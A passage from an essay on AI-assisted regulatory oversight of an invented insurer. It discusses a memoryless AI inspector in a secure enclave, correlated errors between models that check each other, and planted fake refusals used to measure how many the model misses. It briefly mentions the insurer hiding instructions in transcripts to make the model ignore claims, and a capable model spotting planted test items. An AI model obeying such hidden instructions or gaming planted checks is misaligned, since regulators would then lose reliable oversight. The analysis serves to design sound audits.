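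The duty is also hard to breach, since a shareholder must show bad faith and not just carelessness. Directors who sincerely believed a misleading page would probably not be liable. So *Caremark* pushes boards to have a channel for bad news but does little to ensure that what they receive is accurate. To check accuracy, the insurer's board could ask for 20 randomly chosen transcripts with each report, and have internal auditors produce a second summary from the same records using another developer's model. The directors could then ask about any differences between the summaries.

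Better reports can also increase directors' legal risk. If a report lists 300 possible problems, a future plaintiff could claim that the board ignored any of them, so the board's lawyers may prefer a shorter report. Shareholders would then see less too, because Delaware law, since a 2025 amendment, has generally limited their inspections to formal documents such as minutes and the papers that went to the board.

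### An inspector that keeps no copy

Companies often resist inspection because an inspector could leave with their secrets. An AI inspector could read the private records, report one finding and then be erased. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues (2025) describe a general version of this idea, in which a model acts as an intermediary between parties who won't show each other their data. The model keeps no memory afterwards, and its output is strictly limited.

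At the invented insurer, an inspection might go like this:

1. The regulator and the insurer agree on a question, such as how many of last year's 40,000 refusals gave a reason that the photographs contradict. They also agree on the model and its instructions.
2. The model runs in a *secure enclave*, a protected part of a computer that is designed to keep even the machine's owner from reading what is inside. The enclave also produces a signed statement of which software it ran.
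3. The insurer loads the transcripts. The enclave checks them against the nightly hashes that the regulator holds.
4. The model reads everything and releases a single number. The enclave then deletes the records.

Restricting the form of the answer limits how much can leak. A yes-or-no answer reveals at most one bit, and a number between 0 and 40,000 at most about 15 bits (log₂ 40,001), far too little to reproduce a customer's file. A free-text report could contain names or the insurer's methods for spotting fraud. Asking many narrow questions would also be risky, because the number of refused claims on one street might identify a particular household.

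The insurer could try to manipulate the model by hiding instructions in the transcripts to ignore certain claims. The enclave might also fail. In 2025, researchers with physical access to the machines extracted secrets from several commercial enclaves, so the insurer probably shouldn't host the enclave. And if the model answers 900, the regulator still doesn't know which 900 claims those are or whether the model was right, so a court would be very unlikely to fine anyone on that basis.

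The finding could instead determine whether the regulator gets to see more. She and the insurer might agree that if the number is above 200, she can open 50 of the flagged files, chosen at random, with customers' names removed. An honest insurer would then disclose very little, while a regulator who now has only a suspicion would have a definite reason to look further. This seems the most promising use of the idea, but it needs a model that both sides trust.

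### The same model on both sides

The regulator would probably have to get that model from one of a few AI companies, and the insurer's agents may run on the same model. The inspector might then repeat the agents' mistakes. The problem is worse when the company being overseen is the AI developer, because it could train the inspector, set its price and withdraw it. The August inquiry at OpenAI depended on the company's own model and free computing.

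Experiments give some reason for concern about using AI models to check each other. Arjun Panickssery and colleagues (2024) found that language models could often recognize their own writing and tended to score it more highly than other text. Elliot Kim and colleagues (2025) compared the mistakes of hundreds of models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different developers. These models are now old and the tests were mostly multiple-choice, but the trend suggests that better models may not be better checks on each other.

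Using a second developer's model still helps. Suppose the insurer made 500 improper refusals and each of two models misses a fifth of them, or 100. If their mistakes were unrelated, only 20 refusals would go undetected. If the second model also misses half of what the first one missed, 50 would go undetected, which is still half as many as with one model. Models that anyone can download and run would also free the regulator from the developer's terms, though they are usually weaker than the best commercial ones. Caputo suggests that governments write audit rights and the ability to switch vendors into their contracts, and build their own systems for some core functions.

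People can also check a sample of the claims the model cleared. Suppose the regulator's model correctly flags 400 of the 500 improper refusals and clears the other 39,600 claims, including the 100 improper ones it missed. An examiner who rereads 300 of the cleared claims, which takes about 20 days, has only a 53 percent chance of finding any of the 100. If she finds none, she can be fairly confident that less than 1 percent of the cleared claims are improper, but that could still mean nearly 400 claims.

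The regulator could measure the model's misses with less work by adding 100 invented improper refusals to the copy that the model reads. If the model catches 80 of them, it has probably caught about 80 percent of the real ones too, so the 400 it found imply a total of around 500. Allowing for chance in a test of that size, the total is probably between 460 and 560. Airports test luggage screeners in a similar way, by occasionally adding a picture of a weapon to the X-ray of a real bag. This also keeps the screeners alert, and it could do the same for an examiner who has approved hundreds of sensible refusals in a row.

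The accuracy of the estimate depends on how closely the planted errors resemble real ones. If the invented refusals are cruder than the real ones, the model will catch more of them and the regulator will be too confident. A capable model might also detect which claims are fake. The regulator can plant only the kinds of error she has thought of, so she would still need the examiner to read ordinary claims slowly to discover the others.
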